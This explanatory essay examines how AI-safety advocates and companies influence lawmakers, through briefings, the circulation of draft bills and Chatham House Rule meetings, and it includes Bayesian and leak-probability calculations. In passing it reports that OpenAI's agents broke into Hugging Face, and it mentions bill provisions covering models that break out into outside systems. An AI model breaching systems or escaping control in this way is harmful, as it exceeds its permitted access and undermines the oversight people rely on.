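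To update on a signal using Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds she gave before the signal that she had persuaded the lawmaker by the signal's ratio. If she usually persuades one lawmaker in five, the odds start at 1 to 4. A thank-you barely changes them, while public support raises them to 12 to 4, or 3 to 1. Here is the same calculation for 100 lawmakers, 20 of whom she has persuaded.

| What the lawmaker does | Persuaded (of 20) | Not persuaded (of 80) | Chance that she persuaded this one |
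|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks her | 19.8 | 76 | 21% |
| Supports the statement publicly | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Declines to support it | 8 | 76 | 10% |

If 96 of the 100 people she briefed thanked her, a briefer who counted thank-yous would overestimate her support. Counting public supporters instead would give her 16 names, four of them doubtful, and miss eight people who agreed with her but wouldn't say so. Those people can still help. For example, an aide who cannot sign anything may pass a memo to the right colleague.

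Public support is informative because it can be politically risky, but the risk varies. García Martínez reported that early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance than later ones did. When a hundred colleagues have already signed, an unpersuaded lawmaker may add her name to please a friend or to quiet some constituents. If the chance that an unpersuaded lawmaker signs rises from 5 to 20 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 3. Of the same 100 lawmakers, 28 would now sign, but only 12 of those would be persuaded. The campaign's hundredth name is therefore probably weaker evidence of persuasion than its tenth, although it may impress ministers more.

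### Was it the briefing?

A sincere signature shows what a lawmaker believes, but she may have believed it before the meeting. Some of the people who accept a stranger's invitation to discuss the dangers of AI were already worried, and others came because a supportive colleague introduced them. No one has published an independent count of ControlAI's briefings or of the people they persuaded, and the organisation has an interest in reporting good numbers because it seeks donations to expand. It can't easily invent supporters, since they took their positions in public, but the number of meetings that won no support is much harder to check.

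The same lawmakers were also exposed to other possible influences. ControlAI runs an online tool for writing to representatives, and Andrea reported that more than 30,000 people in the US and UK had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages. García Martínez herself credits part of the growth to constituents' letters, sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. A member of Parliament who supported the statement in January 2026 may have done so because of any or all of these.

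A comparison group would help to separate the lawmakers persuaded by a briefing from those who would have signed anyway. ControlAI set out to contact every UK lawmaker, and it could have chosen at random whom to email first. Suppose it had emailed 300 lawmakers immediately and another 300 six months later. In the first group, 90 accept a briefing and 30 of them sign, as do six who were not briefed, for a total of 36. Among the 300 not yet contacted, 18 sign because of the news or their constituents. The briefings then account for 18 extra supporters, or one for every five meetings. Counting every briefed lawmaker who signed would have suggested one for every three.

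This calculation assumes that the emails alone persuaded nobody, and that the two groups didn't influence each other. The second assumption would be doubtful in a parliament, where supporters recruit their friends. If members of the first group talked members of the second into signing, the comparison would understate the effect of the briefings.

### What field experiments have found

Political scientists have run experiments of this kind on other subjects, mostly in American state legislatures. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer randomly chose which members of one legislature received briefings on bills. Briefed members were more likely to cosponsor the bills, which means adding their names as supporters before any vote. Because cosponsorship is public, it is better evidence of a briefing's effect than legislators' thanks. In a follow-up, *Is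 Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), Zelizer found that legislators also took cues from one another, which makes ControlAI's account of support spreading between colleagues more believable.

However, *The Limits of Lobbying*, a later paper by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, found no detectable effect of lobbying on legislators' support. It reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, where lobbyists again approached legislators chosen at random.

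The two findings can both be right. A legislator may see a policy briefing as help with her job and a lobbyist's visit as pressure to reach a particular answer, even if both present similar facts. Experiments in legislatures are also small and can miss a modest effect. Suppose researchers brief 100 legislators and don't brief another 100, and the briefing raises cosponsorship from 10 to 16 percent. With groups of this size, chance often produces a gap of several points, so a real six-point gap would usually fail to reach statistical significance. A null result from such an experiment makes it unlikely that a lobbyist's visit persuades a third of the legislators visited, but it can't show that visits never work.

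Related experiments suggest how large the effects of private briefings might be. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents call randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls raised the chance that a legislator supported it by about 12 percentage points. Jonas Hjort and colleagues tested something closer to a briefing in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They told randomly selected Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, which made the mayors' towns about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

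The mayors could act more easily than a member of Congress can. Reminder letters are cheap and were backed by solid evidence, and a mayor can start sending them without asking a legislature. Mandatory testing of AI models is expensive and disputed, and hundreds of other legislators would have to agree to it. A 10-point effect on one lawmaker's opinion could easily have no effect on the law. However, the Michigan result suggests that the letters ControlAI's followers sent could have moved some lawmakers without any briefing.

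Many political scientists doubt that changing minds is the main purpose of lobbying. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly give facts, arguments and labour to legislators who already agree with them, so that those legislators can do more. That fits Wasil's experience. Four allies who know whom to call and can ask him to check a clause may be more useful than sixty aides who now find extinction slightly more plausible. On this view, an advocate should judge a round of briefings by how much work existing allies did afterwards as well as by how many people it converted.

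### Companies brief them too

Advocates for AI safety are rarely the only visitors. Several British parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. For the US, she quotes the blogger Mass_Driver's count of the federal lobbyists four companies employed in 2024. Amazon had 126, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, a total of 299. Together they could visit every office in Congress in an afternoon, though most presumably spent much of their time on matters other than AI safety.

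Companies may also reach more senior people. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the people attending were political donors, senior policymakers were available three to four times as often. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two political action committees before the 2026 elections. A nonprofit with no money to give will more often meet with an assistant, as Wasil did.

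The industry's effort seemed to be working by May 2024, when Politico reported that a new wave of AI lobbyists was gaining the upper hand in Washington. It also reported that two of the House's leading voices on AI, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, were growing more sceptical of warnings about catastrophe. Safety advocates could no longer count on either man's support, even if they had won it in 2023.

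Yet Obernolte and Lieu had both sponsored safety bills by the summer of 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Obernolte's Frontier Act would require audits of large AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23 with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced systems. That same month, OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. News of the break-in may well have influenced lawmakers more than any briefing by either side, which is another reason to be careful about crediting briefings with what followed them.

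The companies sometimes support regulation as well as oppose it. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House staff in April 2026, and Anthropic later pitched a safety bill of its own. Congress needs to hear from these companies because they know things about their models that no nonprofit can find out, but they choose which of those things to mention. Rival briefings help an aide because she can ask each visitor about the previous one's claims, if she has time to arrange it.

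### The Senate briefing of September 16, 2026

Only one side attended the most prominent private briefing on AI in 2026. On September 9, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders had written to his colleagues, inviting them to a private, bipartisan meeting with experts to discuss the Hugging Face attack and what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. His letter also cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as a failure to take the dangers seriously.

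Sanders had invited three speakers to a one-hour briefing on the afternoon of September 16. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, had left Google in 2023 and begun warning about the technology he helped to create. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development. Ajeya Cotra had taken part in an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. By contrast, company chiefs had been prominent at the Senate's closed forums in 2023. Cotra could describe in detail what the agents had done, but nobody from OpenAI would be there to tell senators whether the company had since fixed the problem.

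The invitation went to both parties. There was no transcript, and the speakers did not testify under oath. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reported in Greek that Hinton proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, and that the Republican senator Rand Paul objected out of concern for innovation. Some other Republicans were more concerned about AI. Republic World's *Tech Leaders Urge AI Oversight As Washington Divides On Regulation* (2026) noted that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI the week before. But President Trump had just dismissed the calls for limits as a conspiracy, and even a closed meeting may have been an awkward place for a Republican to show interest when the host was Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of the Senate. House Democrats had held their own private meeting about AI the previous day.

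The public learned about the briefing mostly from its organisers and speakers. Hinton told reporters that AI was now designing better AI, and that it would get out of control unless people slowed it down. Asked how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit, which cited NBC. He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* (2026) reported in Turkish that Sanders thought members of Congress felt a growing urgency. Tegmark told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that concern was finally breaking through in Washington.

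These remarks don't show what the senators asked or whether the answers satisfied them. Hinton said much the same in the corridor as he had been saying in public for three years, so meeting in private probably didn't make him much more candid. Privacy may have helped the listeners more, for instance by letting a senator ask whether his one-year deadline was a guess, but it is not known whether anyone did. Like polite thanks, Sanders's statement about urgency is weak evidence, because the host of such a meeting would be likely to say it whether or not the meeting had gone well.

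A week later, on September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. The briefing probably did not prompt the bill, because WLRN had reported that the two men announced their plan for the ban on September 3, six days before news of the briefing appeared. The meeting may have been meant to win cosponsors, so a better measure of its success than the bill's introduction would be how many of the senators who attended sign on, compared with similar senators who stayed away. The House had little time to act because members left that week to campaign for the midterm elections, and substantive AI regulation remained stalled in the Senate.

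## What happens when a draft is shown only to staff and selected outsiders?

Two senators may leave a briefing agreeing that somebody should test dangerous AI models before release. They may still disagree about which models are dangerous, who should test them and what should happen if one fails, and neither will notice the disagreement until someone writes a bill. The drafter has to choose definitions, thresholds, an agency, penalties and a budget, and readers can then check how each choice would apply to a real company or accident.

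Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page text by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that settled all five. The middle column below gives the kind of phrase that would be enough in a meeting.

| Choice | In conversation | In the Obernolte–Trahan text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action without meaningful human oversight |
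| Threshold | "The big developers" | Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models |
| Agency | "The government" | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department |
| Enforcement | "Real penalties" | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Cost | "Enough money" | $300 million for the center over three years |

Readers could criticize each entry in the right-hand column. A revenue test, for example, could miss a company that trains a huge model before it sells anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* mentions Safe Superintelligence as a likely case. New York's legislature set the threshold in its own bill, the RAISE Act, at $100 million in training costs, which could cover such a company.

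Many proposals never reach the draft stage. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit, pointed out in 2025 that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had published a one-page framework for AI in September 2023 but had not followed it with a bill. Four other senators took eight months to turn a two-page framework into legislation, which dealt only with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction.

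### What each reader tends to find

An aide who handles technology policy usually reads a draft first. She wants to know whether her boss could support it, so she looks for political problems, such as a clause that would hurt an employer back home. Green-Lowe's staff often heard, "What does group X think about your policy?" Most offices want to back only bills that might pass, and that depends partly on who supports and opposes them. An advocate who can't answer learns that she should have found out what other groups think, but she doesn't learn whether her bill would work.

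A committee's lawyers ask whether the bill belongs to their committee, how it fits existing law and whether it would survive in court. The Center for AI Policy's first bill would have required permits to train and deploy the most powerful systems. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a blog post about that bill, quotes Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute calling the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would be stopping speech in advance. Whether or not he was right, a committee lawyer would want an answer to that objection before taking the bill further.

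Legislative drafters work for the House and Senate as a whole and turn agreed policy into legal language without judging it. They notice when a word has two meanings or a bill assigns a duty to nobody. Software can do some of this work. In a report on AI legislation, the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, mapped how the definitions in a bill depend on one another and searched for circular ones. For example, if a bill defines a "covered model" as one made by a "covered developer", and a "covered developer" as a company that makes covered models, no company can tell whether the law applies to it.

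Federal agencies formally review a draft only when the administration is preparing its own bill or taking a position on someone else's. The White House budget office then sends the draft to the departments for comment, a process known as clearance. Congressional staff can also ask an agency for informal technical advice, which is usually the most an outside group's draft will get. Agencies look for impossible deadlines, missing funding and conflicts with powers they already have. If a nonprofit's bill needs sixty testers and the agency has six, an agency official will probably be the first to say so, though the official may also be trying to protect the agency's authority.

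Allied groups know the subject and want the bill to work, so they look for loopholes and unintended effects. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* went through the Center's text clause by clause, with some sympathy for its aims. Its author thought monitoring should start at a higher threshold than 10^24 training operations, about a tenth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. He couldn't tell what counted as a new "feature" requiring another permit, or whether a button that cleared the chat history would qualify. Officials would score each application, but the bill left the new agency to set most of the criteria, which he worried might favour insiders.

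Opponents look for whatever might defeat the bill. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told New York's governor in its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) that the RAISE Act was vague, held developers liable for other people's misuse and compelled speech. It also objected to states making their own AI rules, and redrafting a state bill could not resolve that objection. The complaint about vagueness deserved more attention because a less hostile reader shared it. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, Jack Clark of Anthropic also found some key definitions too broad or unclear.

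### The Center for AI Policy's bill and its undisclosed edits

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. According to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, the Center had met more than 50 congressional staffers while it was still drafting its model bill. It published the bill in April 2024 and, in *Model Legislation* (2024), offered to adapt parts of it to different readers' needs. A similar bill would have helped Akash Wasil, who had none to show when aides asked for one in 2023.

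The 2024 version would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers of high-concern systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and deployment. In April 2025 the Center published a revision that Green-Lowe described as more Republican-friendly because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said the new version exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would check other developers' systems, but a federal office would still review the audits and issue deployment permits. Green-Lowe didn't attribute the revision to particular comments, although he had presumably learned what Republicans disliked from hundreds of meetings with staff.

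By the time of Green-Lowe's 2025 funding appeal, the Center had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Many were repeat visits, since its staff met most of the aides responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter. Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own bills. He said such edits might, for example, strengthen a safety office, keep its officials financially independent, or give new powers to an agency able to use them. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He said the offices belonged to relatively senior members, but that naming them would be "a serious breach of DC norms".

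Such a norm is understandable, because a lawmaker doesn't want opponents saying that an advocacy group wrote her bill, and an office will stop sending drafts to an adviser who talks about them. But the norm makes the claim very hard to check. An outsider would need to know which bills the Center edited, their wording before and after, and whether the Center had suggested the change. Congress publishes bills once members introduce them, but not the earlier drafts.

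He could try to identify the bills from their wording. The ACLU's researchers compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between 2023 and April 2025, to trace the spread of model legislation. Similar software could search for the Center's phrases in bills from the same Congress. This works best when lawmakers copy long passages, but one of the Center's edits may have been a single sentence. A match wouldn't show who had copied whom, and Green-Lowe could still be right if the search found nothing.

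His claim is modest and believable, but he made it while asking for money, and only he judged that the edits would significantly improve safety. The Center's public endorsements are much easier to verify. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. But an endorsement doesn't change a bill's text, so the Center's best evidence was for work that probably mattered less. A donor could have asked someone she trusted to read the emails and both versions of each bill in confidence, then report only whether the claim was true. The Center could also have asked the offices for permission to name them after that Congress ended.

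Green-Lowe warned that the Center would close unless it found more funding within 30 days. Kraus then announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the Center was shutting down for lack of money, though it might still support a few small projects. New donations did not revive it. In its last normal week, more than a year after the first version of the model bill came out, a colleague finished estimating what the bill would cost the government and the private sector. The offices lost the people who could have explained the edits the next time Congress took up the subject, though the closure doesn't show that the edits were bad.

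### Comments that changed New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone*, 2025) that he sent a first draft to all the major AI developers in August 2024. They returned it with proposed changes marked on the text. He sent out a second version in December and received more changes. The bill became public in March 2025, and he amended it in May and again in June, when the legislature passed it.

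Bores did not say which company had asked for which change. He was more specific about criticism already made in public. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* reprinted an *MIT Technology Review* article describing one of his unpublished drafts. He had studied the objections to SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Unlike that bill, his draft created no new regulator and didn't require developers to be able to shut their models down. Critics had said that the shutdown rule would harm open-source developers, who can't switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. An author can therefore learn from opponents without showing them a draft, if they have already criticized a similar bill.

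The best-documented private change came after New York's legislature had passed its AI bill. The state's governor can ask for amendments as a condition of signing, and in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent the legislature a redline. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had seen the redline, that she had crossed out the original and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53, the law California had passed that autumn. Her version dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The American Prospect reported that it also cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million for any violation.

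AI companies had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely, so their comments very likely influenced the redline. Unnamed sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said it went further than the local technology lobby had asked. The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the law the governor eventually signed went no further in substance than California's, and that companies had led her to temper it. But some of the pressure was public. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had pressed hard during the negotiations while well-funded groups paid for online advertisements and text messages.

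Private comments can change a text a great deal without making it serve its original purpose better. Bores had months to consider each round of comments and could reject a bad suggestion. But after Hochul's redline, he and Gounardes had about ten days to negotiate, and she could veto the bill if they refused her changes.

### How likely is a leak?

Every round of comments gives more people a copy. Suppose again that each reader leaks independently with probability p. The chance that none of n readers leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, the chance of a leak is about 26 percent for 30 readers and 63 percent for 100, and it passes one half at 69 readers. Forwarding makes n larger than the author thinks. If each of the 30 readers sends the draft to two colleagues, 90 people have it and the chance rises to 60 percent.

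In practice, readers' decisions to leak are correlated, mostly because readers react to the same text and the same news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine drafts in ten are uncontroversial and each reader has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking any one of them. The tenth is contentious, and each reader has an 8.2 percent chance of leaking it. The average reader still leaks 1 percent of the time, but the leaks are now concentrated in the contentious drafts.

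| Readers | Independent, 1% each | Quiet draft | Contentious draft | Average draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
| 30 | 26% | 6% | 92% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% | Over 99% | 26% |

With 100 readers, the simple formula greatly overestimates the chance that an average draft will leak and greatly underestimates it for a contentious draft, which also does the most damage if it gets out. One leak can also lead to others, since a reader who would never send a reporter the file may confirm that it is genuine once the reporter has it.

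Anthropic circulated a draft bill narrowly, but it became public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published ideas as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices". Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the document was last edited on September 29. Politico published it on October 16.

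Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the provisions that angered AI safety groups. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the developers they checked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. thezvi argued that a real incident, the Hugging Face attack, wouldn't have met the thresholds for blocking a model. In response to such criticism, Cimino said the draft did require developers to report a model that broke out and got into outside systems.

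Within four days of publication, Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the clause overriding state laws. Cimino also said that the company was working on rules for evaluators and on ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. Outside readers had found faults that remained in the text after its private circulation. The congressional offices' comments have not been published, so they may have raised the same points, and Anthropic may have planned to fix some of them anyway. But it had to make its corrections in public, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

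### When the author picks the readers

The risk of a leak gives an author one more reason not to show a draft to opponents. Suppose nine allies each have a 1 percent chance of leaking it and one opponent has a 20 percent chance. Adding the opponent raises the chance of a leak from 9 to 27 percent, about the same as for a list of 31 allies. The author could show the opponent a later version, which would do less damage if it leaked, but by then the author may be less willing to change it.

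Access also depends on whom the drafters already know. In June 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin on an industry-funded trip. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The trip doesn't prove that anyone changed the bill, but an aide with a question about a clause will find it easier to call someone she met there than a start-up she has never heard of.

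If a draft goes to a biased list of outsiders, the effects can spread far beyond one bill when other lawmakers copy the text. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that California's SB 243, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots, won the support of several industry groups after its sponsors weakened some of its stricter requirements. The following year, states including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington introduced similar bills. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that industry had contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills, and that some of those already enacted exempted most of the popular chatbots. A parent whose child had been harmed by one of those chatbots would probably have asked whether the bill's definition covered it.

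The obvious remedy is to invite known critics to review the draft, but they may decline. Bores told Transformer that some companies engaged substantively with his early drafts, while venture capital groups in California chose not to and later spent heavily against the bill. Because he had invited them, they still had less reason to complain that they weren't consulted.

In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis convened a task force of opposing groups, including the state chamber of commerce and a consumer health group, to write the text. Its meetings were not fully public, but it released a draft in March 2026, and lawmakers introduced a nearly identical bill on May 1. Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026) reports that the main change was to tighten companies' right to avoid penalties by fixing a violation within 90 days. Adam Fox, who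 represented the consumer group, warned legislators that further changes might upset the compromise. Outsiders had several weeks to read the draft, but by then every group on the task force had a reason to defend it unchanged. A senate committee approved the bill unanimously four days after its introduction.

An author can also publish a record of the comments she received and what she did about them. The nonprofit might report that a large developer found 30 days too long for security patches, and that the new text exempts patches that add no capabilities. It could identify commenters by type rather than by name, so readers could see that no small developer had commented. The White House provided no such record in 2026 when it announced that its framework for defining the most advanced models was complete. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the White House disclosed neither the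 framework's contents nor its reviewers.

A record of comments can't include objections from people who never saw the draft. A group of state lawmakers working on AI bills for 2025 planned to address this by releasing draft model bills at the start of the year and taking feedback in online sessions, according to an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A small developer who learned of a bill this way could still object before any legislature voted on it.

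## What do meetings under the Chatham House Rule add?

At a meeting under the Chatham House Rule, a company engineer can criticize a draft bill aloud, and anyone who hears the criticism may repeat it but may not say whose it was. If she wrote the same comment in the margin of the draft, she would leave evidence that her employer helped to shape the bill.

### The terms of the Rule

The Rule can cover all or part of a meeting. In Chatham House's current wording, participants are "free to use the information received", but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor that of anyone else who attended. A participant may therefore repeat the engineer's point about security patches, but may not name the engineer or the engineer's employer, or tell anyone that the nonprofit's director was there.

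Chatham House devised the Rule in 1927 and refined it in October 1992 and again in 2002. The wording as of 2001 also barred participants from mentioning that they had heard something at one of the institute's meetings. The current text has no such ban, presumably because of the 2002 revision. Some organisations still use the stricter version, which appears in *The Chatham House Rule*, a page from ICDS, an Estonian defence institute. Under the current text, a host can publish a readout of "what participants told us at our workshop". The older text forbade this because it names the meeting as the source.

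In 2001 Chatham House explained that the Rule lets people speak as individuals and express views that their employers may not share. It used the Rule mostly for smaller meetings, such as those about unfinished work or politically sensitive subjects. An early policy draft is usually both unfinished and politically sensitive. Chatham House could discipline members who broke the Rule, but many other organisations have no penalty and depend on participants feeling morally bound to follow it.

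Participants in a meeting under the Rule may share what was discussed, even on social media, according to IoD's *What does the Chatham House rule actually mean*, a guide from a British association of company directors. The guide calls it a common misconception that the discussion must be kept secret. "Off the record" is usually stricter, but it has no agreed text, and people disagree about whether they may use what they heard privately.

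| Terms of the meeting | May participants repeat what they heard? | May they name the speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | Yes |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | No, nor anyone else who attended |
| Off the record | Usually not in public | No |
| Fully confidential | No | No |

The Rule therefore protects the person who makes a proposal more than the proposal itself. If the director suggests tests with no deadline, another participant can publicise the idea the next day. Participants may not reveal that it came from her, but it can still make a bad first impression. But a good idea can also reach people who would have dismissed it if they had known who proposed it.

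Details in a remark can also identify its speaker. Suppose six of the thirty people at the workshop work for AI companies. A comment attributed to "a person at an AI company" could have come from any of the six, but if it also mentions running a security team, perhaps only one of them fits. A careful participant will leave that detail out. But such details can help people judge a remark, and a senator's aide who hears that the tests would be cheap would like to know whether the speaker has ever run one.

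### Three AI meetings

Organisers of AI meetings have applied the Rule in different ways. OECD (2023) summarised the first meeting of its Expert Group on AI Futures, which looks at how AI might develop and what governments should do about it. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, held a workshop in Singapore with the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes the testing of AI systems. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* covers a closed session at the seventh Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London in 2025.

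| | OECD expert group | Singapore workshop | Athens Roundtable session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 13, 2023 | December 3, 2024 | December 4, 2025 |
| Who attended | More than 50 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society | More than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries | 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of AI companies and national AI safety institutes |
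| What the hosts published | Points of agreement and disagreement, individual suggestions, and a list of names | A summary of "some common views", without names | Analysis and recommendations based on an anonymised transcript |

The OECD named every participant and their employer. Read literally, the Rule forbids this, though the participants may have agreed to it. The list included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the summary, the experts disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A reader might guess, perhaps wrongly, that the person from Meta defended these models because Meta releases them.

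The summary did give disagreements their own section, as the experts had asked, because they would rather acknowledge different views than force a consensus. But it also listed as a point of agreement that "some experts" thought governments tended to regulate hypothetical harms too early. A lawmaker who opposes regulation could cite this as the group's view, and nobody outside the room could tell how many people held it.

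Concordia AI's summary has a similar problem. It includes the judgment that formal testing standards might be premature, which bears directly on a bill that requires tests. A senator's aide should worry about the bill if government testers said this, but she might give it less weight if it came from companies that would have to take the tests. She can't find out who said it, and Concordia AI warned readers not to assume that participants endorsed the whole summary. The summary is more careful elsewhere. It attributes a call for early warning systems to "some participants" and says there was no consensus on how far to restrict models' knowledge of biology.

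The London session left the fullest record. The Future Society, a nonprofit, transcribed the discussion, removed the names and analysed the text using software called deliberAIde. With a transcript, whoever writes the readout doesn't have to rely on one person's notes, and a trusted outsider could check the readout against the transcript in confidence. But a transcript can leak, and a distinctive remark can identify the speaker even without a name. The organisers said that their recommendations did not represent consensus but had "gathered notable support", though they didn't define "notable".

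The discussion did clarify at least one question. Participants disagreed about whether an AI incident must have caused harm or could also be a near miss. A narrow definition would miss early warnings, while a broad one could give regulators more reports than they can handle. The Future Society recommended that governments require reports of severe incidents and let companies report near misses voluntarily, a distinction that a drafter could put directly into a bill.

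No government's policy can be clearly traced to any of the three meetings. The OECD group planned to produce recommendations for governments to review, but that was only a plan. The Future Society recommended national databases of AI incidents and mentioned that India had recently announced one, but didn't claim that the session had influenced India's decision. If another country now set one up, it would be hard to tell which meeting had influenced it, because the London session built on an OECD workshop held in Paris three weeks earlier. People carry ideas from one meeting to the next, and under the Rule they can't say whom they got them from. The lack of a traceable link is therefore only weak evidence that the meetings had no influence.

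### Meetings between rivals

Anonymity matters more when a participant's government or employer might punish her for being helpful. In *International AI safety dialogues*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advised organisers of unofficial meetings on AI safety, especially between American and Chinese experts. Little research existed on such meetings, so they relied on handbooks for unofficial diplomacy, their own knowledge of AI governance and a few earlier cases, including the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control. They acknowledged having limited experience of AI safety dialogues, so their advice is untested but informed judgment.

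Guest and colleagues recommended the Rule because it lets participants speak more freely and keeps useful proposals from becoming controversial over who made them. An American senator, for example, might reject a good safety test because a Chinese laboratory had suggested it. The group thought these benefits outweighed the loss of accountability when private experts met, but perhaps not when governments did.

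Guest and colleagues were less sure whether organisers should also hide the list of attendees. Some people will attend only if the public doesn't know, and one controversial attendee can damage the reputation of everyone else. But well-known names make a meeting more credible. As a compromise, organisers could publish some names and say that they are withholding the rest. Guest and colleagues thought it neither possible nor desirable to hide who attended from the participants' governments. They also expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, which might limit what they could say. The Rule does little to reassure a researcher who fears that a colleague in the room will report on him.

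The Rule hides who spoke but leaves everyone free to use the information, which is a problem when participants work for competing companies. Suppose an engineer explains how her company discovered that a model could write dangerous computer viruses. A competitor might learn from her explanation how to make its own model more capable. Companies that fear this may not send their staff. If the technique spreads, progress could also speed up before safety measures are ready, and more developers might gain the ability to do harm. Guest and colleagues therefore suggested separate guidelines against sharing technical details, along with a focus on broader concepts. This makes the meeting safer but a poorer test of a policy, because without technical details participants would find it hard to judge, for example, whether a government laboratory could complete its tests in 30 days.

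A meeting about the dangers of AI can also increase people's interest in the technology. Guest and colleagues reported that they and people they knew had repeatedly seen others respond to warnings about powerful AI partly by wanting their own group to build it sooner. They advised facilitators to focus on safety and spend little time on military uses, because discussing those encourages people to think about winning a race.

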